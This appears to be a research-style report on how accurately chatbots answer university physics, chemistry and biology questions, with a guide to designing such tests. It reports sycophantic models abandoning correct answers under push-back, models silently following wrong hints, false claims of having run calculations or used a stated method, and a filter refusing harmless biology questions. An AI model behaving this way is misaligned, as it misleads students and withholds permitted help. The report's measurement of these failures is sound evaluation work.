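Calculation problems allow a stricter test, because changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong. In one problem used by Ran and colleagues, wind blows at speed u through a box of air of length L and height H over a city. The air arrives with a sulphur dioxide concentration b, and each square metre of the city emits the gas at a rate q. The concentration over the city is b + qL/(uH), which is 19.75 micrograms per cubic metre with the textbook's numbers and 18.15 with one altered set. A model that still answers 19.75 for the altered set has probably memorised the original answer.

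*SciDA* (2025) applies this idea to about 1,000 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers, from ByteDance, Peking University and other institutions, took the problems from olympiads, training books and university textbooks. More than 20% of the problems were private or newly written. For each problem, the researchers marked the numbers that could vary, set a sensible range for each number and wrote a program to calculate the correct answer. Every model answered the original version of each problem and five versions with random numbers. The results have 14 entries, including three versions of GPT-4o and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with a code tool.

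Every model did worse on the altered versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 52.2% to 36.9%, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 28.5% to 12.1%. The researchers conclude that contamination is widespread. They also write that scores fell most in mathematics and physics, because these subjects rely on a small set of familiar numbers that models can memorise. The results by subject support this for GPT-4o but not for o3.

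| Subject | o3, original | o3, altered | Share of score lost | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, altered | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82% | 50% | 40% | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 49% | 33% | 33% | 24% | 13% | 47% |
| Physics | 37% | 28% | 24% | 20% | 9% | 55% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 42% | 24% | 25% | 7% | 72% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 967 problems, 147 of them in biology. A 33-point fall on 147 problems is far too large to be chance. So o3's score fell most in biology, where, according to the researchers, memorised numbers should matter least.

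### Other reasons for a fall

Changing a problem's numbers can make it harder even for someone who has never seen the original, because textbook writers often choose numbers that work out neatly. A right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of exactly 5. With legs of 3.37 and 4.12, the hypotenuse is about 5.32, and a model without a calculator has more chances to make an arithmetic error.

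New numbers can also change the physics of a problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that they change its mathematical constraints. Suppose a block is released from rest on a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.2. It slides down with an acceleration of g(sin 30° − 0.2 cos 30°), or about 3.2 metres per second squared. If a random draw changes the coefficient to 0.7, the same formula gives −1.0, but the block stays where it is. An answer-key program that uses only the formula would mark the right answer wrong. *SciDA* tried to prevent such faults by limiting the ranges of the numbers and checking each program on five sets of them, but it does not report an independent check of the altered keys.

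The two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the arithmetic matters.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original numbers | Altered numbers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a code tool | 46.1% | 27.0% | 19.1 points |
| With a code tool | 49.8% | 38.3% | 11.6 points |

The tool reduced the fall in score by about 40%. It added 11 points on the altered versions, so many of the errors there must have been calculation errors. It added only 4 points on the originals, either because their arithmetic was easier or because the model remembered some of the answers. The experiment does not show which. The remaining fall of 11.6 points could come from remembered answers, faulty answer keys or both.

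The scoring rule can also lower a score. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 physics problems with three altered versions of each. o3's score fell from 79% to 51%, which they present as evidence that models rely on memorised patterns. But a model earned credit for a problem only if it got every altered version right. If o3 had a 79% chance of answering each version correctly and the three results were independent, it would get all three right 49% of the time (0.79³). Results on versions of the same problem are unlikely to be fully independent, so the rule may not explain the whole fall, but it could explain much of it.

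### A repetition with models from 2026

Ran and colleagues also built their own test from 13 undergraduate and graduate textbooks on the atmosphere and environment. Of its 436 problems, 346 have five versions with altered numbers. The models answered by writing programs, so awkward arithmetic could not lower their scores. The researchers counted an original problem as solved if the model was right in at least two of three runs. They counted the altered set as solved if the model met that standard on at least three of the five versions.

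| Model | Original numbers | Altered numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B with reasoning | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43.1% | 44.5% |

None of the 16 model settings showed a significant difference between the original and altered problems after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The majority rule could hide some failures, but not many. When answers to the altered versions were counted individually, 87.4% were correct, compared with an average of 89.6% for the originals under the majority rule. Rewording the problems made no significant difference either.

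The researchers also checked whether wrong answers to altered versions repeated the original answer, and only 173 of 10,430 did. In one of a few striking cases, 12 models gave the original answer of 680.5 instead of 741.3. So some memorisation occurred, but it had little effect on the scores. For most models, an advantage of less than about 2 points on familiar numbers could have gone unnoticed.

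Qwen-2.5-72B also did no worse on altered numbers, although it is about as old as the GPT-4o version in *SciDA*. This suggests that the studies' results differ more because of the arithmetic, the answer keys and the choice of problems than because of the age of the models, so they don't show that newer models have stopped relying on memory. Many of the *SciDA* problems are at olympiad level, so their solutions may also be easier to memorise than to work out.

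### Choosing a method and carrying it out

A wrong number can come from choosing the wrong method or from making a mistake while carrying out the right one. *SciDA* separated the two by examining the wrong answers that o3 and GPT-4o gave to 50 problems in each subject (35 in chemistry for GPT-4o). It counted a wrong formula or flawed reasoning as a logical error, and arithmetic slips, confused units and insufficient precision in an otherwise sound solution as calculation errors.

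For both models, calculation errors made up at least two thirds of all errors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In biology, logical errors were almost as common as calculation errors. The researchers suggest that models have seen less biology in training, but they did not test this. In the *UGPhysics* review described earlier, by contrast, flawed reasoning and missing knowledge were more common than arithmetic errors. The altered numbers in *SciDA* probably account for some of the difference.

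Rounding too early can easily make a correct method give a wrong answer. For example, 1.0487 − 1.0321 = 0.0166, but rounding both numbers to three significant figures first gives 1.05 − 1.03 = 0.02, which is about 20% too large.

Graders handle rounding in different ways. Raman and colleagues round the key to as many significant figures as the model reports. If the key is 2.0513, an answer of 2.05 is correct but 2.0500 is wrong, because the key to five figures is 2.0513. Zhang and colleagues specify the unit and the number of figures in each question and accept an error of up to 1%. A difference in units can also make a correct key look wrong. When Ran and colleagues checked the multiple-choice test for bad keys, 2 of the 21 suspicious problems had a correct key in a different but equivalent unit.

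A looser tolerance raises a score only if the wrong answers are close to the correct ones. Loosening the grading rule nearly doubled o3's score on the chemistry problems in *QCBench*. On the atmospheric science test, raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% added only 2 to 3 points, so most of the wrong answers were off by more than 20%.

By 2026, code tools made little difference to the best models on textbook problems. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 97.6% of the 436 problems right when it wrote programs and 95.6% when it worked in prose. Without reasoning, it scored 90.8% and 88.1%, so reasoning helped it more than code did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning did slightly better in prose. The code tool helped much more in *SciDA*, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all versions by 10 points, but those problems were harder.

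Code still helped with certain kinds of problem. One was to find the diameter of a particle with two electric charges that moves through air as readily as a smaller particle with one charge. A correction in the formula depends on the unknown diameter, so the solver has to guess a value, calculate a better one and repeat until the value settles, which a program can do. In one run, GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote the right formula but stopped after one pass and gave 178.7 nanometres instead of the correct 151.6.

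Another problem is about water vapour near a cloud droplet. The flow of vapour is −D times the gradient of its concentration, where D is a constant and the minus sign means that vapour moves towards drier air. When the problem was written in prose, four of six model settings dropped the sign in all three attempts. One of the four produced the correct formula but then switched to "calculating the magnitude" and left out the direction.

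A tool can also affect which method a model uses. Rising moist air cools by 9.8 degrees per kilometre and forms fog when it reaches its dew point. The dew point also falls, by about 2 degrees per kilometre, so the gap closes by only about 8. Air that starts 6.1 degrees above its dew point therefore forms fog after rising 0.76 kilometres. GPT-5.5 without reasoning left out the falling dew point in all three prose attempts and gave about 0.61. The programs it wrote included the falling dew point and gave the right answer every time.

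A chatbot without a tool may still write as if it had used one. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten responses in which a model falsely claimed to have run a calculation. One response included the result of a check by a grading program that does not exist. All ten came from smaller or older models. The search covered only explicit claims in the final responses, so it may have missed other cases.

### Extra, missing and misleading information

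Real problems often contain facts that the solution does not need. For example, a question may give the mass of a simple pendulum, although the time it takes for a small swing depends only on its length and gravity. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that adding a single irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Those models are old and the problems were elementary, so the figure is no guide to how current chatbots handle university science. Direct evidence on irrelevant facts in university science questions is scarce.

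The effect of removing helpful information is better documented. Textbook problems often supply a formula or a constant, and Ran and colleagues removed these from 169 problems. The strongest of the four models they compared lost 1.8 points, while a small model with 9 billion parameters lost 18.5. A student who uses a small chatbot may therefore get better answers by including the relevant formula from the course.

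If a question lacks essential information, a chatbot should say so. GPT-5.6-Sol did this with the electron problem that gave no distance or speed, but one case does not show how reliably it does so. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems with the question deleted. Some models still often gave the original answer, with the same working. The researchers see this as a sign that the models had memorised the problems. However, a model may also infer the obvious question from the facts, as models do when they see only the answer options.

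Eltahir and colleagues describe a way to measure how often a model gives an answer when none of the choices is correct. They delete the correct answers to some questions from their shared lists of answers and allow the model to reply that none fits. The false-answer rate is the share of those questions that the model answers anyway. They also count how often the model wrongly declines a question whose answer is still on the list, since a model could otherwise do well by declining everything.

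Trick questions change a condition so that the usual method no longer works. Ran and colleagues made 67 of these by altering one detail in each of a set of problems from their test. They calculated in advance what a model would answer if it used the usual method anyway. Counting only problems whose original version it could solve, the weakest of nine model settings failed 36% of the altered versions, and the strongest failed 3%. The models did worst on questions that pushed an approximation beyond its valid range, solving only 42% of them. On one such question, seven of the nine settings gave exactly the predicted wrong answer.

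The 3% is probably too low for frontier models in general, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 changes and the researchers kept a problem only if a frontier model could solve it. The failures still resemble those of GPT-5.6-Sol in physics, where the model applied a correct result about exploding projectiles to a case that the result did not cover.

A chatbot can also ignore an explicit instruction about the method. One problem is to calculate how far from a chimney people can still smell the smoke on a completely overcast night, with the instruction to use Turner's coefficients. Only 2 of 48 attempts with code succeeded. Many of the prose answers used Briggs's coefficients instead and got about 0.47 kilometres rather than 0.54. In 21 of the 23 responses with this substitution, the chatbot stated that it was using Turner's coefficients. A student would have to compare the numbers in the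 working with the table in the textbook to notice the error.

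## Repeated questions, disagreement, stated confidence and refusals

A benchmark score measures how often a chatbot answers correctly when the tester asks each question in a fixed way and accepts the reply. Students may repeat a question, dispute the answer or ask how sure the chatbot is. Even a chatbot that can solve the problem may then give a wrong answer, and a safety filter may stop it from answering.

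### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each new token depends on the ones already written, so a single different draw can change the final answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If a token has probability p at the standard temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model is about to write the direction of an induced current and, at temperature 1, has an 80% probability of writing "counterclockwise" and a 20% probability of writing "clockwise". At a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the model writes "counterclockwise" 94% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it does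 so 67% of the time. At zero, it always picks the likelier word, although rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still make two runs differ. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but it also makes the model repeat an error more often when the likelier word is wrong.

In the relative-motion test, GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right about the pendulum in free fall 60% of the time. A student who asked twice would get one right and one wrong answer about 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the disagreement would show that one of them was wrong. The model consistently made the same error about the drone and the boat, so asking again would only have made the student more confident in the wrong answer.

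Stable errors also account for most of the marks that GPT-5.6-Sol lost on the corrected *UGPhysics* problems. A student who asked it four times and always recognised the right answer would gain less than 2 points over a student who asked once.

Accuracy can also change with the language of the question. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London presented a report on how well up to 33 models answer climate questions. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the models averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili, where the error rate was nearly twice that in English.

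### The Washington State University study

The best-known study of repeated questions is *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), led by a marketing professor at Washington State University. Its questions came from business research, although it is often cited as evidence about science. The researchers collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in nine marketing and management journals, then asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each one was true or false. An answer counted as correct if it matched the article's finding.

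To judge these hypotheses, a model has to predict the result of a particular study, whereas a textbook question has a settled answer. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published finding may be wrong. They used GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than the full GPT-5, for the 2025 test.

| Result | GPT-3.5, mid-2024 | GPT-5 mini, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
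| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right and some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy when the article rejected the hypothesis | 13.6% | 16.4% |

News reports mostly quoted 60%. HealthDay (2026) wrote that ChatGPT "scored 60%" and presented the study as a test of scientific and medical claims. The 60% is the raw score of 80% corrected for guessing between two options, (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5). A teacher marking a true-or-false test would normally report the 80%.

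The correction also wrongly assumes that a guesser would be right half the time on these hypotheses. GPT-5 mini got only 16.4% of the rejected hypotheses right, so for its overall accuracy to reach 80%, at most 24% of the hypotheses could have been rejected ones. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues attribute the 60% to Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for how often each answer occurs, but kappa calculated from the published percentages could be at most about 0.23. GPT-5 mini thus did barely better than always agreeing, though this is only weak evidence about its performance in physics or chemistry.

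In the study by Cicek and colleagues, the answers varied across ten repeats on only 13.2% of the hypotheses, or about 95 of them. Some of these were evenly divided, and in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek describes several cases with five "true" and five "false" answers. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that more than a quarter of the hypotheses had at least one wrong answer in ten. This figure is easy to misread as a measure of inconsistency, but about half of those hypotheses were answered wrongly all ten times.

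Taking the most common of GPT-5 mini's ten answers would have raised accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points over a single attempt. The model was right three times or fewer on 17.9% of the hypotheses, and a majority vote would have been wrong on all of those, so the vote could have scored at most 82.1%.

### Disputing a correct answer

GPT-5 mini's bias toward answering "true" may be related to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that this training can reward keeping a conversation pleasant over making a necessary correction.

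For the UNESCO and UCL report, researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by inventing evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. If all the initial answers were correct, about a quarter of them became wrong at the first disagreement and about a third were wrong by the end.

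At that rate, expressing doubt is a poor way to check an answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right and the student expresses doubt about every answer. If the chatbot abandons a quarter of its correct answers, it loses 22 or 23, so it ends up with fewer than 80 right even if it corrects all ten mistakes. Asking again in a new conversation is a better check, because nothing there indicates that the student doubted the first answer.

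### A test with undergraduate mechanics

The test closest to coursework is *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), from Boston University. It uses 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support bridges and roofs. Students in statics, a first course in mechanics, learn to calculate the forces in the bars. About half of the problems came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote the rest. Two independent calculation methods had to give the same answer to each problem, so errors in the answer key are unlikely.

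In one published example, three bars form an equilateral triangle that rests on its two lower corners, and a load of 50 kilonewtons presses down on the top corner. The two sloping bars share the load equally, so each carries a compression of 50/(2 sin 60°), or 28.9 kilonewtons.

The researchers first had 13 models solve the problems. They then gave each model a correct solution from a supposed student, who insisted that the solution was wrong. The student wrote that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. Every problem included a diagram, so these results are not from text-only questions.

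| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

A model's ability to solve the problems did not reliably predict whether it would defend a correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon solved almost the same number of problems, but Sol rejected 44 of the 200 correct solutions and Argon rejected 3.

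Some of these rejections may come from models that could not solve the problem themselves, so Apostolakis and colleagues also calculated the rates using only problems that the model had solved. On those problems, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. The three models with downloadable weights rejected 35% on average, and the ten others 12%.

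The researchers never asked a neutral question about a correct solution, so a model that tends to find fault with any student's work would get the same score as one that gives in to pressure. The wording is also unusually forceful. A human tutor told that the professor and the answer key both disagreed might hesitate too, but could still check the forces at each joint.

The models could do such checks. When a solution contained a deliberate error and the student asked only whether the solution was correct, every model found the faulty step at least 90% of the time. But the error was nearly always in the first or second step, which made it easier to find.

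The share of problems that GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed was 19 percentage points lower for newly written problems than for textbook ones. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may be less likely to abandon familiar solutions, but they did not test this. If they are right, students working on their own lecturer's problems are more likely than those working on textbook problems to be told that correct work is wrong.

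### Pressure to accept a misconception

Kasneci and Kasneci tested how chatbots respond to a student who holds a misconception and wants them to accept it, unlike the student in the truss experiment, who was right but had doubts. They used 252 introductory misconceptions from six subjects, including physics, chemistry and biology. The student states the misconception, the chatbot replies, and the student then presses for agreement in one of three ways. The table shows how often the chatbot's next reply endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

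| Student's argument | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms that do not apply, such as relativity in a basic mechanics problem | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| "My notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models had almost the same overall rate but were vulnerable to different arguments. Across both models, the rate was 17.5% in chemistry, about 13% in physics and 10.4% in biology. How confidently the student spoke made little difference to GPT-5.2.

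These percentages depend heavily on who marked the replies. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged all the replies, and GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own. The two judges disagreed on 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed these and counted 520 as failures.

Kasneci and Kasneci also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and counted 10 as failures. If that share holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the true failure rate is closer to 23% than to 14%. But a gentle reply can be hard to tell from a concession, so another reader might pass some of the replies they failed.

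### Wrong hints in the question

A user can also influence the answer before the chatbot gives one. Young tested this with 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. Twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights answered each question without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributed the wrong answer to an expert professor at Stanford.

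The table shows how often a model switched to the hinted answer, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint after a switch, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Source of the wrong answer | Switched to it | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 54% | 79.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 47% | 77.7% |
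| An expert professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% |
| A label that looks like part of the test's data | 26% | 69.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% |

The counts do not quite match Young's text, where the professor's opinion ranks second. Chance explains few of the switches, since the models switched to the wrong option in about 3% of cases when Young only moved it to the top of the list.

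The professor hint is the most relevant to students, who may well write "my lecturer thinks it's B". The hints about answer keys and graders are less natural. The one about unauthorised access told the model to use the information, so a model that complied may have been following an instruction rather than showing sycophancy. The questions also cover subjects besides science, since the MMLU sample came from all 57 of that test's subjects.

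Many replies gave no sign that the hint had influenced the answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' internal reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Part of this gap may exist because the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a reply of a single letter cannot mention the hint. But when a chatbot shows only its final answer, the student cannot tell whether that answer came from the science or from the student's own suggestion.

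### Calibration

A chatbot would be much more useful if it reliably warned users about doubtful answers. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated chatbot gives 80% confidence for each of 100 answers, about 80 are right. The table gives invented figures for an overconfident chatbot.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
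| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 140 | 119 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of questions, is 8 points. This chatbot's confidence is still useful, since its answers at 95% are right more often than those at 60%. But a student who trusted the 95% figure would expect 7 of the 140 answers given at that confidence to be wrong, when 21 are.

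A chatbot's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and says "80% sure" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

ChemBench, the 2024 chemistry test, also examined confidence. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that the models could not accurately evaluate their own performance. Those models are now old, but a model's knowledge can improve faster than its ability to judge its own answers.

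The business study allows a rough check of a newer model, using agreement between repeated answers instead of stated confidence. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses. That answer was right for 72.9% of all the hypotheses, or 84% of the unanimous ones. When its answers varied, only about 54% were right. Disagreement between attempts was a useful warning, but about one unanimous answer in six was still wrong. The figures for a science test would differ, but the physics errors that recurred across attempts suggest that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer there either.

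Calibration is also hard to measure in very accurate models. If a model's stated confidence is 99% but only 97% of its answers are right, it makes three times as many errors as that confidence implies. On 100 questions, that means three expected errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a convincing explanation is worth

Many students judge an answer by its explanation. This helps less the more often wrong answers come with convincing explanations. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the student finds the explanation convincing for 99% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation then has a 90.8% chance of being right (0.891/0.981), less than one percentage point above the chatbot's overall accuracy.

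If the student now does a check that only 20% of the wrong answers pass, the chance that an answer that passes is right rises to 97.8% (0.891/0.911). These percentages are invented, but they show why a specific check is much more useful than a general impression. In the truss example, the student can check that the two sloping bars each push up on the top corner with 25 kilonewtons, which together balance the 50-kilonewton load.

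Chatbots sometimes give convincing explanations of wrong answers. Kasneci and Kasneci describe fluent, well-structured replies that justify the student's misconception instead of correcting it. In the chimney problem, most of the responses that used Briggs's coefficients attributed them to Turner. Young's results also indicate that an explanation may leave out what changed the answer. An explanation is therefore weak evidence for an answer until the reader checks it, but it is still useful because it contains steps to check.

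### Refusals by safety filters

A chatbot may also decline to answer because a filter classifies a question as dangerous. Developers use these filters to keep people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they can wrongly flag ordinary biology or chemistry questions.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the clearest example of a chatbot that screens questions by topic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that before any prompt reached the model, a separate program checked it for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal for these questions unless they had switched on this fallback.

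Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable 5 refused. With those answers included, the GPQA Diamond score was 93.2%. Counting refusals as failures lowered it to 55.6% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

Fable 5's knowledge of science was the same for both scores. The scores match 369 and 220 correct answers out of Vals AI's usual 396 questions. If so, 149 of the correct answers came from Opus 4.8, which means Fable 5 refused at least 149 questions (38%). It answered at most 247 and got 220 right, an accuracy of at least 89%. The lower score, 55.6%, therefore describes what a user without the fallback would have received and is a poor estimate of the model's knowledge.

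The filter had less effect on broader tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and most of these were science questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions on average, but most sessions have nothing to do with biology or chemistry.

Even school-level questions could trigger Fable 5's filter. In a test on the website seconds0, the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless questions from MMLU. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is small and the site little known, but its results are consistent with the high refusal rates the professional evaluators found.

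Students can see a refusal and look for the answer elsewhere, but a silent switch to another model is harder to notice. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log, so even professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had replied.

Anthropic later loosened the filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products, according to its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026). The company expected far fewer fallbacks on educational questions. If the same reduction applied to GPQA Diamond, refusals would fall from at least 38% to about 6%, but the 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing and may not carry over to exam questions.

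Refusals barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model. Vals AI (2026) found that counting fallbacks as failures lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 91.59% to 91.58%, a difference of about one question in 12,000. A student with an ordinary biology or chemistry question would therefore rarely notice a filter on that model. The models in the February 2026 genetics study refused no questions.

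The next version, Fable 5.1, still had the problem to some extent. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes refusals as frequent on biology and cybersecurity tasks. Vals AI again used other models as a fallback, so the 93.4% it lists for Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond may include their answers. The biology software company LatchBio also found that Fable 5.1 refused many biology requests, including harmless ones, and often stopped partway through an analysis. LatchBio's tasks involve research data, so they are a better guide to laboratory work than to textbook questions.

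## How to design a test of a chatbot's science answers

A university lecturer might want to know whether first-year students can rely on a particular chatbot for physics, chemistry and biology. The lecturer can't tell from published scores, because they come from other questions and often from another version of the model. The lecturer and a few colleagues could instead run their own test of about 300 questions. Most of the work is writing and checking the questions, since the chatbot's answers are quick and cheap to collect.

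### The claim

The lecturer starts with a claim that the results could contradict: this chatbot, without tools, correctly answers more than 90% of typed first-year exam questions at the first attempt. The claim does not cover pictures, follow-up questions or advanced courses.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining in advance what a test measures and what it excludes (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). It also considers it best practice for evaluators to write down and approve their plan before collecting data. A lecturer who has included the threshold in such a plan can't lower it to 85% after a disappointing result.

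The claim should also specify whether it covers only these 300 questions or all questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalised accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because estimates of generalised accuracy include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The lecturer cares about next year's questions too, so generalised accuracy is the right measure.

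### How many questions the claim needs

If the chatbot's true accuracy were exactly 90%, its score on 300 questions would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 percentage points. At the usual 95% confidence level, supporting the claim that its accuracy is above 90% requires a score at least 1.96 standard errors above 90%, or at least 281 correct answers. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 95% would reach 281 about 88% of the time. One with a true accuracy of 92% would do so only about one time in six, even though the claim is also true of it.

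Ranking two good chatbots takes many more questions. Suppose their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each answers its own random sample. The number of questions per chatbot is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally good chatbots to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 95% and 97%, n is about 1,500.

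Giving both chatbots the same questions reduces this number, because only the questions on which their results differ matter. If d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right and δ is the difference in accuracy, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ².

About 780 questions are enough to reliably detect a difference of 2 points when there is disagreement on 4% of the questions. With 300 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the smallest difference the lecturer could reliably detect is about 3 points. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example in which scores vary more between questions. A test of 300 questions is therefore suitable for the lecturer's claim but not for ranking the best models.

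A chatbot that answers all 100 questions in a test correctly could still have a true error rate of about 3%, since a chatbot with that rate has a 4.8% chance of making no mistakes (0.97¹⁰⁰). By the same standard, one that answers all 25 questions in a shorter test could have a true error rate of about 11%.

### How many attempts per question

The lecturer plans to ask each question four times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 1,200 answers. This gives a better estimate of first-attempt accuracy than asking once, and shows how often the answers change. Repeats provide no information about topics the test leaves out, so they don't replace additional questions.

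Asking each question repeatedly may make a chatbot's score only slightly more precise. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, missed five of the corrected *UGPhysics* problems on all four attempts and lost only six other marks. By a rough calculation, at most a quarter of the variance in its score came from answers that changed between attempts, so even unlimited attempts would have reduced the standard error by no more than about 13%.

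Asking each question several times helps more when two models are compared question by question, which is called pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 164 programming questions on which models score about 50%. With one attempt per question and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the variation in question difficulty, so most of what remains is variation between a model's answers to the same question, which averaging can reduce. Averaging would help less with chatbots that keep making the same errors.

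### The grid of questions

The lecturer picks five topics in each science and four types of question: short facts, calculations, multi-step procedures and written explanations. The procedures include reaction mechanisms and the translation of RNA into protein, where chatbots showed weaknesses in earlier tests. The biology topics include ecology and experimental design, which medical tests largely leave out. Writing five questions for each combination of topic and type gives 300 questions (15 topics × 4 types × 5 questions), with 100 in each science and 25 of each type within a science.

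Sorting questions into easy and hard would be less useful. NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA Diamond and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

None of the questions has answer options, because options help a chatbot correct or guess its answer, and students usually type questions without them. Multiple choice would make marking easy and consistent, and it suits a test of whether students could use a chatbot on a multiple-choice exam.

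Marking the full working would reveal correct numbers reached by faulty reasoning, but it takes far longer, and two lecturers may disagree about partial credit. The lecturer therefore decides to mark most questions on the final answer, mark explanations against a list of required points, and have experts read the working in a sample of answers.

### Writing the questions and solving them blind

The writers produce six drafts for each combination of topic and type, or 360 in total, so they can drop one in six. Some drafts are new, and others are existing exercises with altered numbers.

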